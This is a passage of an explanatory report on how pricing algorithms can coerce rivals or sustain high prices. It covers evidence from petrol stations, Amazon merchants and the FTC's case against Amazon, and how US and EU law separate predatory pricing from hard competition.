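With both, A's rule is to charge 1.93 if B charges exactly 2.15, and otherwise to charge its best reply, $(2+p_B)/3$. If B charges 1.50, A instantly drops to 1.17 and B earns 0.69. B's best price other than 2.15 is 1.14, to which A replies with 1.05, leaving B with 0.76. B earns the same by charging 2.15, so it gains nothing from a lower price. A could make complying strictly better for B by offering it slightly more profit.

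A must commit to its pricing rule because it would otherwise be tempted to undercut B. With B at 2.15, A could drop its price to 1.38 and earn 1.44 instead of 1.21. B would then earn only 0.17, so it would never charge 2.15 if it expected this. B can safely charge the high price because A cannot rewrite its rule.

### Why coercion can be worse than collusion

Under perfect collusion, each seller earns 1.00. If A coerces B, it needs to leave B only the 0.76 that B could earn by disobeying, and A can keep the rest. If both start at a price of 2 and A lowers its price to 1.76 while B stays at 2, B's profit falls to 0.76 and A's rises to about 1.20. A earns slightly more if it instead sets its own price at 1.93 and pushes B's up to 2.15, because B's higher price sends some of its customers to A.

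Colluding sellers would not choose these prices, because together they earn 1.97 instead of 2.00. A accepts the smaller total because its own share is larger. Consumer surplus also falls, from 1.00 under collusion to 0.97, because the increase in B's price harms buyers more than the small reduction in A's price helps them. In this example, the outcome is still much closer to collusion than to competition, where consumer surplus is 2.25.

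A doesn't need perfect speed to benefit. With full commitment, it earns more than its share of collusive profits once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.5, although B's price exceeds the collusive price only when $\alpha$ is above about 0.8. If A's speed advantage is small, B earns more than A, because A keeps its price high and B can undercut it for most of the period. Adding rivals weakens coercion slowly. With ten slower rivals, prices under maximum speed and commitment are still 18% above the competitive level.

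### How a rival can learn its way to a high price

The example so far assumes that B knows A's rule. Brown and MacKay also considered a rival that observes only its own prices and profits and may not know that A exists. It raises its price again if its last increase brought in more profit, and lowers it if the increase brought in less. If A used the same method and both set their prices at the same time, they would end up at the competitive price.

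Against such a rival, A uses a smoother rule and always charges the same fraction of B's price. With instant responses, its best choice is about 92%. The formulas for this market give B the following profits:

| B's price | B's profit if A stays at 1.00 | B's profit if A charges 92% of B's price |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 1.50 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 1.73 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
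| 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 |

If A's price did not change, B would lose customers by charging more and would return to 1.00. Because A raises its price along with B's, B loses few customers and learns that higher prices are more profitable. B stops at 1.73, where A charges 1.60 and earns 1.07, still more than A's share of collusive profits. B also earns more than it would under competition, so its accounts would show no sign that a rival had manipulated it.

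In one simulation with $\alpha = 0.7$, prices reached this kind of equilibrium after about 20 periods. When Brown and MacKay added random changes in demand, prices still reached it on average. Coercion is much faster than the learning in Calvano and colleagues' experiment because only B has to learn, while A's owner has worked out the rule in advance. The model does not address whether a learning seller in A's position would find such a rule by itself.

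The model also gives A a lasting speed advantage. If B bought equally fast software, the advantage would disappear, and Brown and MacKay suggest that firms might race to reprice faster. A platform that hosts both sellers could prevent such a race by deciding who may reprice quickly. In their model, a platform that cares at least as much about buyers as about sellers' profits gives neither seller an advantage. A platform that cares only about the sellers' joint profit gives A full commitment and sets $\alpha$ at about 0.8. A platform that also sells its own goods would want the fast algorithm for itself.

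### When learning slowly pays

In Brown and MacKay's model, responding faster to a rival's price always increases A's profit. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) instead let sellers choose their software's learning rate, and show that a faster rate can reduce a seller's profit.

In one example, two sellers can each charge a high or a low price. Both earn 8 if both charge the high price, and both lose 1 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the seller with the low price earns 9 and the other loses 3. Whatever the other charges, each seller does better with the low price, so both algorithms end up charging it. Until then, both sellers benefit from any period when both prices are high.

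Switching to the low price raises a seller's profit by 1 (from 8 to 9) if its rival charges the high price, and by 2 (from −3 to −1) if its rival charges the low price. If A's software moves to the low price sooner, B's software therefore gains more by following, and the profitable period ends earlier. In this example, A does best with a learning rate of about 0.91 when B's is fixed at 1. The effect reverses if profits are such that switching to the low price gains more against a high-priced rival than against a low-priced one. Each seller then wants its software to learn as fast as possible.

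Prices become competitive in every version of this model, so it does not describe lasting collusion. But simulations in which sellers end up at the competitive price don't show that pricing algorithms are harmless, because buyers pay the prices charged before then. Firms may also prefer software that takes a long time to reach the competitive price.

### The low prices behind the high ones

The prospect of a price cut keeps prices high both when sellers learn to punish each other and when a fast seller coerces a slow one. An observer may rarely see the cut. In Brown and MacKay's example, A charges 1.93 period after period, and would charge the low prices in its rule only if B disobeyed.

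Unlike a predator, which gives up profit during a price war, A sacrifices no profit in the period when it carries out its threatened price cut, because the lower price is its most profitable response to the price B has chosen. A's price also never falls below cost. Production costs nothing in the example, and A's rule sets a price of at least 0.67 even if B gives its goods away. A could make the threat harsher by promising to sell at cost, and Brown and MacKay find that this would push B's price even higher.

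Coercion also works only if the rival stays in the market, whereas predation is profitable because it drives the rival out. In the example, A would earn 1.67 per period if B left, compared with 1.21 from coercing it. Predation is the better plan if B is weak and no other firm would replace it. Against a rival that can survive a long price war, coercion gives A most of the benefit immediately and without a period of losses. A firm with fast pricing software might therefore switch between the two, depending on how long it expects its rival to survive a price war.

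## What have pricing algorithms done in real markets?

Pricing algorithms have raised prices in some markets and lowered them in others. In small German petrol markets, margins rose when every station appeared to have adopted pricing software. Merchants on Amazon's marketplace cut their prices when they first turned on such software. No documented case shows an algorithm learning predatory pricing by itself. Amazon's price cuts against Diapers.com in 2010 come closest to predation, but Amazon's managers planned them.

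### What the software on sale can do

The vendors of most pricing tools for online sellers do not claim that their software learns by itself. *Pricing Algorithms Out of the Box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2025) studies the market for repricers, programs that change a seller's prices automatically. The 2024 version of the study lists 185 repricers from 130 firms. Vendors advertised 55% of them as using AI, but only 27% as self-learning. Calzolari and Hanspach could not inspect the software, and vendors have an incentive to exaggerate. The survey also leaves out programs that companies write for their own use.

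A fixed-rule repricer might keep a price 5 euros above the cheapest competitor's, as long as the margin stays above a chosen minimum. A self-learning repricer receives a goal and experiments with prices to reach it. Some vendors let the seller choose a goal other than profit, such as increasing revenue or clearing stock. Like the agent that filled rooms at the expense of its rates, software with such a goal could price below cost even if the seller had no prospect of gaining from a rival's exit.

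### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must disclose their prices, so pricing software can track competitors' prices in real time and researchers have a detailed record. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used this record to study what happened when such software became widely available in 2017.

Stations did not announce that they had adopted algorithmic pricing, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. They tracked how many times a day a station changed its prices, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to crude oil prices and local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017, according to a summary by team members Clark and Ershov (2023) in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

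A station may buy software because its business is already improving, and its margin would then have risen anyway. To account for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of support from its head office. That support makes adoption more likely but should not depend on conditions around any one station. The results could still be wrong if the brands that supported adoption also changed their pricing in other ways in 2017.

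Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none did. In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and the same co-authors found that margins rose by 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted and did not change where only one did.

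A 40% higher margin raises the pump price by a much smaller percentage. If a station sells petrol at €1.40 a litre with a margin of 8 cents, the increase is about 3 cents, or 2%.

After every station in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Clark and Ershov compare this to punishing a seller that undercuts. Part of the result may come from the method, because stations were identified as adopters partly by how fast they responded. The difference between cuts and increases is more informative, since the test for adoption covered responses to both.

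There was no increase where only some stations adopted the software, which also fits mutual punishment better than coercion, because under coercion one fast seller is enough to raise prices. But the researchers do not know which software each station used, or whether it learned its responses or followed rules a programmer had written. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the petrol brands or the software firms.

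Data from Sweden show directly which stations used which algorithm. Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, found that only a few stations used AI between 2021 and 2023. Their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. Because so few stations used AI, most of those that did probably faced competitors that didn't, so the result doesn't contradict the German finding. Fixed-rule algorithms were common in Sweden, and in two-station markets they responded to price cuts faster than people did.

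People can undo the effect of pricing software because they decide whether to use it. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, tested this in a laboratory with 300 participants playing sellers. They offered some participants a Q-learning algorithm that had learned to charge the monopoly price and to punish undercutting for one period. One group could hand over their pricing completely, and another could receive recommendations. By the last of five games, prices were lower in both groups than among participants without an algorithm. Some participants had overridden the algorithm's recommendations, and others had undercut sellers who relied on it.

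### A retailer that lost its fast view of rivals

In Australia, petrol prices rose after one large retailer lost quick access to its competitors' prices. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) studied the change in Melbourne. The country's five major petrol retailers had been sharing every station's price every 15 or 30 minutes through Informed Sources, a private platform whose data drivers could not see. In 2014 the Australian competition authority sued the platform and the retailers, alleging that they used it to propose price increases and punish anyone who did not follow.

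Under a settlement in December 2015, Coles agreed to leave the platform for five years, while the other four retailers stayed. The platform then sent people to record prices by hand once a day at three-quarters of Coles's stations, according to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026). Coles's competitors could therefore still follow its prices, but Coles could no longer follow theirs as closely.

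| Change after the settlement | Coles | The other four retailers |
|---|---|---|
| Margin per litre (Australian cents) | +5.9 | +3.4 |
| Market share | −33% | +45% on average |
| Daily profit | +4% | +38% to +77% |

Margins rose by around half, which Byrne and colleagues estimate added A$33 million a year to the retailers' profits. Coles changed its prices less often than before and reacted less to nearby stations, so its competitors could raise their own prices knowing that Coles was unlikely to undercut them soon. This pattern matches Brown and MacKay's theory of fast pricing, in which the slower seller charges more and gains less.

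The study covers one settlement in one city, so a change of strategy at Coles around the same time could explain part of the increase. The daily data help to rule this out because they show how prices changed within days of Coles's departure. Three of the five researchers had worked on the court case, two for the authority and one for the retailer 7-Eleven.

This depended on who could see whose prices and did not require learning software. It shows that slowing one seller down can raise prices instead of restoring competition.

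### Amazon merchants that undercut and reset

On Amazon's marketplace, several merchants often sell the same product on one page. Most shoppers use the page's main purchase button, in the "Buy Box", and Amazon usually gives that sale to one of the cheapest offers. A merchant therefore gains a lot by slightly undercutting the others.

Many merchants use repricing software that undercuts the cheapest competitor until the price reaches a minimum set by the merchant. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2024) compared prices before and after merchants began using such software. The merchants' own prices fell 16.93%, and market prices fell 9.67%.

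Repricing companies then developed "resetting" rules to escape these price wars. Suppose two merchants sell the same kettle, and each one's repricer undercuts the other by 10 cents, down to a minimum of $16. If both start near $20, the price soon falls to $16 and stays there. But if one merchant's rule raises its price back to $20 whenever the price reaches the minimum, the other's repricer still undercuts it by 10 cents and so moves up to $19.90. The price then falls again, averaging about $18 over each cycle.

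The second merchant hasn't agreed to anything and may not know about the reset. Its price rises because it is set to stay just below the competitor's. On products with fewer than six serious competitors, adopting a resetting rule eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4%. In Musolff's model, if merchants kept choosing the most profitable of the available rules, the average price over the cycle would reach the monopoly price. This is still a prediction, because such cycles were relatively rare in the data.

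In one case in the records, Amazon and another merchant repeatedly cycled their prices for a running shoe. The merchant kept undercutting Amazon, and Amazon matched each cut. When the price reached its low point, Amazon raised its price and the merchant soon followed. The cycles lasted less than two hours on average and moved the price by only about ten cents. The merchant's estimated margin was 35% at the average price, which is high for a seller competing with Amazon on an identical shoe.

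People wrote the options in these repricers, and each merchant chose the minimum price, the maximum price and whether to reset. Such a repricer would price below cost only if the merchant had entered a minimum below cost. The effect of pricing software on Amazon's prices may also vary by product. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* presents data from the site suggesting that algorithms can be associated with lower prices where shoppers find it hard to search.

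### Amazon and Diapers.com

Amazon is the best-documented single seller, because legislators and competition authorities have obtained many of its internal records. In October 2020 the majority staff of the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee used some of these records in *Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets* to describe how Amazon had treated Diapers.com, a fast-growing online shop owned by Quidsi.

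According to the report, Amazon's managers saw Diapers.com as a leading short-term competitor and wanted to match its prices whatever the cost. In 2010 an executive wrote that Amazon had started a more aggressive "plan to win" against it. Amazon cut its diaper prices sharply, and that November it agreed to buy Quidsi, the owner of Diapers.com, for about $545 million. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reviewed the purchase and allowed it.

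The records are strong evidence that Amazon was targeting one rival, but weaker evidence of how much profit it sacrificed. At a hearing in July 2020, committee member Mary Gay Scanlon said an internal statement appeared to show Amazon willing to lose more than $200 million on diapers in a single month. Brad Stone's *The Everything Store* (2013) reports a much lower estimate from Quidsi's executives, about $100 million over three months. Neither figure compares Amazon's prices with its average variable cost, a comparison a court would want.

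The case also bears on McGee's argument that buying a rival is cheaper than fighting it. Stone reports that Walmart offered more for Quidsi than Amazon did, but that Quidsi's founders feared an even harsher price war if they accepted Walmart's offer. If so, the price cuts helped Amazon buy its rival, much as secret price wars had helped American Tobacco buy its rivals a century earlier.

Recoupment is harder to establish. Amazon later scaled back some of its discounts for parents, but competition from Walmart and other large shops limited how far it could raise diaper prices. In 2017 Amazon closed Diapers.com, saying it had been unable to make the business profitable. A reputation for fighting rivals might have been worth more to Amazon than higher diaper prices, but nobody has measured this.

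Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told the committee that using diapers to attract new families was a traditional idea, and that he remembered Amazon matching competitors' prices. No court has ruled on whether the price cuts were predatory.

Stone writes that Quidsi's executives saw Amazon's diaper prices move whenever Quidsi changed its own, and concluded that Amazon's software was tracking Quidsi's prices. But the emails show that managers had chosen the target and the strategy, and the software carried out their plan.

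### Matching discounts and Project Nessie

The FTC's current case against Amazon, filed with a group of states in September 2023, is mostly about high prices. It accuses Amazon of illegally maintaining a monopoly. Part of the complaint concerns software that tracks other online shops and quickly copies their discounts. According to the FTC, as cited by Brown and MacKay, Amazon estimates that it can detect price changes on thousands of popular products within hours, almost anywhere on the internet.

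The FTC alleges that this matching discourages other shops from offering discounts. Suppose a small shop and Amazon both sell a toaster for $25, and the shop cuts its price to $23 to win customers. If Amazon matches the cut the same afternoon, the shop gains few new buyers and earns $2 less on each sale it would have made anyway. After a few attempts, the shop may stop offering discounts.

Amazon's price matching is hard to judge because shoppers benefit whenever it matches a price. Many shops advertise price matching as a service to customers. The FTC alleges that Amazon's matching does harm by discouraging other shops from offering discounts, so the agency has to show what those shops would have charged without it.

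A second program, Project Nessie, raised prices. According to the FTC, it identified products on which other shops were likely to follow a price increase by Amazon. Amazon raised the price and, if the others followed, kept it high. The FTC says this brought Amazon more than $1 billion. It also alleges that Amazon turned Nessie off during big sales events and the holiday season, when customers and the press were paying more attention, and turned it back on afterwards.

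An Amazon spokesman said in 2023 that Nessie was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. He said that it ran for a few years on a subset of products, and that Amazon scrapped it because it did not work as intended. No court has yet tested the $1 billion figure.

The FTC describes Nessie as a tool that Amazon created to raise prices where other shops would follow. In the FTC's account, people at Amazon supplied this strategy and decided when to use it. The software may have learned from past data to predict which shops would follow, but that is different from learning that such price increases are profitable. Nessie also had little in common with predation, because it worked only if the other shops stayed in business and raised their prices too.

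### Where the cases against Amazon stand

On 30 September 2024, John Chun, a federal judge in Seattle, allowed the FTC's claims to proceed, including the one about Nessie, and dismissed some of the states' claims under their own laws. At that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they could amount to a violation, so the ruling does not establish that Amazon did what the FTC alleges. Chun left Amazon's argument that its practices help competition for later.

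After a government shutdown, the two sides asked for a seven-week delay, and Chun moved the start of the trial again, to 29 March 2027 (MLex, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*, 2025). The date had not changed by 30 November 2026, when Rhodes (2026) reported in *Price Fixing* that both sides had filed their final pretrial answers. Chun will decide the case without a jury.

Much of the pretrial dispute has been about evidence of what Amazon's managers intended. The FTC accused them of using self-deleting messages to hide the purpose of Amazon's pricing rules, and Amazon replied that it had never hidden anything. In July 2026 the judge ordered Amazon to hand over several documents it had withheld as confidential legal communications, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*. Such documents could show what Amazon's engineers designed its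 pricing programs to do.

California sued Amazon separately in 2022. The state alleges that Amazon forbids merchants to offer lower prices on other sites, and that those who do can lose the Buy Box or even their right to sell on Amazon. It also alleges that Amazon worked through its suppliers to raise prices at other shops. Amazon says it only declines to promote offers that are not competitively priced. In April 2026 a state court refused to rule for Amazon before trial on a key part of its defence, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Delivers Prime Victory Against Amazon in Ongoing Price Fixing* (2026).

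California had also asked the court to stop Amazon's alleged price-fixing before the trial. Godoy (2026), in *Judge likely to deny California's bid to stop Amazon's alleged price fixing*, reported that the judge was leaning against the request at a hearing on 27 August. The judge later refused it because the state had not shown that an order was necessary to prevent impending injury, according to MLex's *Calif. AG fails to justify preliminary injunction against Amazon, state judge says*. The decision leaves open whether Amazon fixed prices.

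California's trial was due to begin on 19 January 2027, but the judge has since called a January start unrealistic. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute between Amazon and the FTC over whether the federal trial must also be rescheduled.

Shoppers are also suing Amazon, claiming that they paid more for goods from independent sellers on Walmart's and eBay's marketplaces because of Amazon's pricing policies for its suppliers. In October 2026 a federal judge in Seattle allowed some of them to sue as a group, according to Law360's *Consumers Win Partial Class Cert. In Amazon Antitrust Suit*. The ruling did not decide whether Amazon raised the prices.

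### Has an algorithm learned predation outside a simulation?

There is no documented case of a pricing algorithm learning predation by itself in a real market. Amazon's managers chose to target Diapers.com and to cut prices steeply. The German fuel stations may have used software that learned, but the evidence concerns higher margins, not a price war that drove a station out of business.

The lack of a known case of predatory pricing learned by an algorithm is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Researchers outside a company can usually see its prices but not its costs, so they cannot tell whether it is selling at a loss or at a small profit. They also rarely know what goal the software was given. A small merchant's exit from an online marketplace may go unnoticed.

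Repricing companies hold some of the missing information. The company that supplied Musolff's data recorded the costs its clients reported, competitors' prices and each client's pricing rule. A researcher could search records like these for merchants that sold below cost until a competitor left and then raised their prices. If a merchant's repricer followed fixed rules, the minimum price the merchant chose would show whether a person had authorised the losses. If the repricer learned, the researcher would also need the goal it was given and a record of the prices it had tried.

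## How does the law tell predatory pricing from hard competition?

American and European courts both start by comparing a firm's price with its own costs, but they differ on what else an accuser must prove. In the United States, the accuser must show that the firm was likely to earn its losses back later. EU law doesn't require this, and it can prohibit even a price that covers variable costs if the price was part of a plan to eliminate a rival. A price above average total cost is almost always safe from a predation claim in either system.

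Whatever rule they apply, courts will sometimes punish a firm for competing hard and sometimes fail to punish predatory pricing. American judges worry more about the first mistake.

### Why American courts doubt claims of predation

In *Matsushita Elec. Industrial Co. v. Zenith Radio* (US Supreme Court, 1986), American television makers accused Japanese manufacturers of keeping prices high in Japan and using the profits to sell televisions cheaply in the United States. Selling for less abroad than at home is dumping under trade law, but the American firms sued for damages under the Sherman Act, so they needed evidence of a predatory conspiracy.

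The Court found the alleged plan implausible. A predator's losses are certain, while its gains depend on driving rivals out and then keeping new sellers away. Several predators would also have to share the losses, and each would gain by leaving them to the others. After two decades of alleged predation, the American firms RCA and Zenith still had the two largest market shares, about 40% combined. The Japanese firms' combined share had grown from a fifth or less to almost half, but no lower court had found that they could charge monopoly prices.

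The long delay matters because later profits have to cover the early losses plus interest. Suppose a firm loses $10 million a year for 20 years and could otherwise have earned 5% a year on the money. To break even over the following 20 years, it would need about $26.5 million a year in extra profit.

The Court therefore required stronger evidence than usual from plaintiffs whose claims make no economic sense. It cited a consensus that predatory schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful". The evidence behind that consensus was thin. The Court's sources included McGee's disputed study of Standard Oil and Koller's small survey of court cases.

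### What an American plaintiff must prove

American courts use a two-part test from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). Liggett, a cigarette maker that sold cheap generics, claimed that its competitor Brown & Williamson was giving wholesalers such large rebates that Brown & Williamson's generics sold below cost. Liggett said the aim was to make it raise its prices, so that cigarette makers could go on charging high prices for their brands.

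Liggett had to prove that Brown & Williamson's prices were "below an appropriate measure" of its costs, and that the company had a reasonable prospect of recouping its losses. A plaintiff suing under the Sherman Act must meet a somewhat higher standard, a "dangerous probability" of recoupment. The plaintiff must show that the target would probably give in, considering both firms' finances and the length of the below-cost pricing, and that prices would then stay high long enough to repay the losses with interest. A court can dismiss the claim before trial if new firms could easily enter the market, or if the accused firm could not produce enough to serve its rivals' customers.

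The Court reasoned that without recoupment, buyers enjoy lower prices. A firm's losses alone are not enough for an antitrust claim, even if its competitor acted out of "pure malice".

Liggett's account of recoupment was hard to believe. Brown & Williamson had only 11–12% of the cigarette market, so it would have paid for the price war alone and then shared the gains with every other cigarette maker. For the company to break even, the industry would have had to earn about $9 in extra profit for each $1 the company spent. The Court accepted that a firm could recoup its losses through tacit collusion, but held that Liggett's evidence was too weak to put to a jury.

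The Court gave two reasons for protecting prices above cost. Such prices may reflect a firm's greater efficiency, and even when they do not, judges cannot single out the harmful price cuts without discouraging useful ones. The Court said this protection should cover a firm that cuts its price to a competitive level to show a maverick that undercutting the group is unprofitable. The price cuts that simulated sellers use to punish undercutting would therefore usually be lawful in the United States if prices stayed above cost.

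American courts were not always so lenient. The US Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly* describes an earlier ruling that allowed liability even for prices above average total cost, if the plaintiff had clear and convincing evidence that the prices were predatory. By 2000, no plaintiff had won a predatory pricing case on the merits in federal court under the 1993 test.

### Which costs count?

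The Supreme Court did not decide which measure of cost is appropriate, because both sides in Liggett's case had accepted average variable cost. The choice of measure became decisive when the government sued American Airlines. The government lost and appealed to the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which ruled in *United States of America v. AMR Corporation* (2003).

About 70% of the passengers boarding at Dallas/Fort Worth airport flew with American. The case covered four routes from there on which low-cost airlines had challenged it, including Vanguard's route to Kansas City. On the route to Wichita, American also cut its fares and added seats, then largely reversed both changes after the low-cost challenge ended. Passengers and seats are rounded to the nearest hundred:

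| | June 1994 – May 1995 | October – December 1996 | July 1997 – June 1998 | July 1998 – June 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fare | $99–108 | $58–61 | $88–102 | $100–123 |
| Passengers per month | 3,900–5,600 | 10,100–11,000 | 7,000–8,400 | 5,700–8,300 |
| Seats per month | 21,300–32,100 | 44,800–47,600 | 29,900–33,800 | 25,900–33,800 |

The government argued that the added seats lost money and made sense only to drive out the low-cost airlines and warn others away from Dallas. Nobody disputed that American's fares covered average variable cost on each route as a whole. But that average can hide losses on the added flights. Suppose a route has ten flights a day, each bringing in $15,000 at a variable cost of $10,000. The airline adds five more, which together cost $50,000 and bring in $30,000. The new flights lose $20,000, yet the route still earns $180,000 against variable costs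 of $150,000.

The government's experts tried four ways of isolating the added flights, and the court rejected all four. Two of their calculations spread almost all of American's costs over its routes, including the costs of its flight academy and general advertising, which American would have had to pay even if it had abandoned a route.

Under another calculation, a fall in the whole route's profit counted as a sign of predation. The court objected that this would condemn profitable expansion. In its example, a route has revenue of $20.6 million and costs $18 million to run. A new flight costs $500,000 and brings in $1 million, but reduces revenue from the route's other flights by $600,000. The route's profit falls from $2.6 million to $2.5 million, although the new flight covers its own costs.

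This example is less reassuring than the court suggested, because the airline spends $500,000 to gain only $400,000 in revenue and would need some other reason to add the flight. But a before-and-after comparison cannot establish predation, because the passengers who moved from the airline's other flights might have left for a competitor anyway.

The remaining calculation compared revenue from the extra passengers with the costs that American could have avoided by not adding the flights. The court did not object to this kind of comparison, but American's accounting system used arbitrary formulas to divide the cost of ticket agents, ramp workers and security among its flights, so the figures did not show what the new flights had cost. The court ruled for American without having to consider recoupment.

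The decision still left the government better placed for future cases. The judges said they did not share "the incredulity that once prevailed" about predation, and they refused to make average variable cost the only permissible measure of cost. WilmerHale warned that this gave firms with low variable costs a new reason to worry about predation claims. Airlines are the classic example, because even a drastic fare cut rarely takes their prices below average variable cost.

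### The European test

The EU test comes from a 1991 judgment of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, against the Dutch chemicals company AKZO. AKZO sold benzoyl peroxide for making plastics and for bleaching flour. In 1979 ECS, a small British company that depended on selling flour additives, began selling to plastics manufacturers too. AKZO's managers threatened to cut their flour-additive prices, below cost if necessary, unless ECS withdrew from the plastics market. One manager wrote a detailed plan for offering ECS's customers loss-making prices.

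The Court treated prices below average variable cost as abusive, because a dominant firm has no reason to lose money on every sale except to eliminate competitors and raise prices afterwards. Prices between average variable cost and average total cost are abusive if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. The Court was concerned that such prices could ruin an equally efficient rival with less money to survive on, as in the theory of the long purse.

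The two benchmarks can be far apart. In 1981 one grade of benzoyl peroxide cost AKZO about £298 a tonne in variable costs and £558 in total. These figures depended on the Court's decision to count wages as a fixed cost, which it made because AKZO's wage bill had not risen and fallen with its output.

A plan can be easy to prove when managers write it down, as AKZO's did. The European Commission also accepts indirect evidence, such as how long and on what scale the firm sold below cost, and whether it targeted particular customers. A plan to reduce competition in general is enough, even if it doesn't name a victim.

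EU courts do not require proof of recoupment. In *Tetra Pak II* (1996), a case against a packaging company, the Court of Justice held that authorities must be able to penalise predatory pricing whenever it puts competitors at risk of elimination. In *France Télécom* (2009), which concerned cheap internet access sold by the company's subsidiary Wanadoo, the Court confirmed that the Commission may consider recoupment but need not prove it.

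The difference from American law is smaller than it looks, because the EU test applies only to dominant firms and the Commission considers barriers to entry when deciding whether a firm is dominant. A firm that new sellers could easily challenge will therefore often escape liability in both systems. But a dominant firm may also be unable to recoup its losses because its rival has a rich owner and will not leave the market. In the EU, the dominant firm could then be punished for a price war that benefited only buyers.

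Requiring recoupment risks missing predation, because the gain may come in a different market from the loss. AKZO was willing to lose money on flour additives to protect its larger business in plastics. Someone who looked for recoupment only in flour additives could have missed that motive.

In AKZO's case, the Commission also argued that a price cut could be anticompetitive even if the price stayed above cost. EU law now protects prices above average total cost from predation claims, a position the Court of Justice took in *Post Danmark I* (2012). METI, Japan's economy ministry, describes that case as being about charging customers different prices.

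The European Commission adopted its first guidelines on exclusion by dominant firms on 3 September 2026 and withdrew its 2009 guidance, according to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU*. The new guidelines keep the cost thresholds from the AKZO judgment. They bind only the Commission but may guide national courts and authorities, according to the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse*.

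Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, objects that the guidelines give the Commission considerable room to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful. This objection is weaker for predatory pricing than for other conduct, because a firm can compare its prices with its costs in advance. It is strongest when prices fall between the two cost benchmarks, where the outcome depends on how the Commission interprets the firm's intentions.

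### Qualcomm and the cost of designing a chip

In 2019 the European Commission fined the American chipmaker Qualcomm €242 million for predatory pricing. It found that Qualcomm had sold some of its 3G chipsets below cost to two important customers, Huawei and ZTE, between 2009 and 2011. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU General Court Upholds Qualcomm’s Strategic Predation as Abusive in Landmark Ruling* quotes the Commission's explanation that Qualcomm wanted to stop Icera, a small British start-up with little money, from gaining the reputation and scale to challenge it.

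Qualcomm targeted its low prices at two customers, so it avoided losing money on most of its sales. According to The Star's *EU court confirms Qualcomm's antitrust fine, with minor reduction* (2024), Qualcomm argued that these prices could not have excluded rivals because the chipsets in question made up only 0.7% of the market. The EU General Court rejected this argument in *Qualcomm, Inc. v European Commission* (2024). It held that the Commission did not have to show that the low prices covered a minimum share of the market or had actually excluded anyone.

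A chip may be cheap to make but very expensive to design, so comparing its price with average variable cost would reveal little. The Commission instead used long-run average incremental cost, which includes development money already spent. Suppose a chip costs $5 to make and $100 million to develop. If the firm expects to sell 20 million chips, the average cost is $10, and a price of $7 is below cost. If it expects to sell 50 million, the average cost falls to $7 and the same price breaks even. The verdict can therefore depend on how many sales the firm expected.

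The General Court reduced the fine only slightly, to about €238.7 million, according to SCL's *General Court largely upholds the fine imposed on Qualcomm* (2024). The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-819/24 P* (2025) records that Qualcomm appealed to the Court of Justice on 28 November 2024. The company disputes, among other things, how the Commission reconstructed Qualcomm's prices and allocated development costs. The September 2026 guidelines still cite the General Court's judgment as authority on these points.

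That judgment came 15 years after Icera first complained in 2009, and long after Nvidia had bought the company. A fine that comes so late cannot save the company that complained, though it may deter other firms.

### Economists' tests and the mistakes they invite

The use of average variable cost comes from a 1975 article by the American law professors Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner. They proposed making prices below short-run marginal cost unlawful and all higher prices lawful. They accepted average variable cost as a substitute because ordinary accounts do not record marginal cost.

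Average variable cost is a poor substitute for marginal cost when a factory is close to full capacity. Suppose a factory can make 100 units at 6 each and another 20 on overtime at 12 each. Its average variable cost is 7, so a price of 8 looks lawful, although the firm loses 4 on each of the last 20 units. Areeda and Turner's rule also clears any predator that can drive out rivals while covering its variable costs. In the Munich experiments described earlier, pricing algorithms drove out rivals without ever charging less than their own unit cost.

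A profit-sacrifice test can catch some of these cases. It compares the firm's actual profit with what it could have earned by pricing differently, so a price above cost can still count as predatory. But the court must estimate profits the firm never earned. Pieroth and colleagues could calculate the sacrifice in their simulated market because they knew demand and every firm's costs, but a judge rarely has that information. A firm may also give up profit because it misjudged demand or wanted to win loyal customers. The test would also miss cases where an efficient firm drives out a rival with the price that earns it the most in the short run.

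The no-economic-sense test is more lenient. Conduct fails the test only if it would have been unprofitable without the elimination of rivals. Suppose a firm could earn 300 at its best price but chooses a price that earns 100 even if its rivals stay. It has sacrificed 200, but it passes the test because the lower price is still profitable. The US Department of Justice in effect used this test against American Airlines, arguing that an airline has no efficient reason to add capacity that costs more than it earns. Conduct that saves the firm a little money but harms buyers a great deal can pass the test. An honest mistake may fail it, since a price cut that went wrong can look senseless afterwards.

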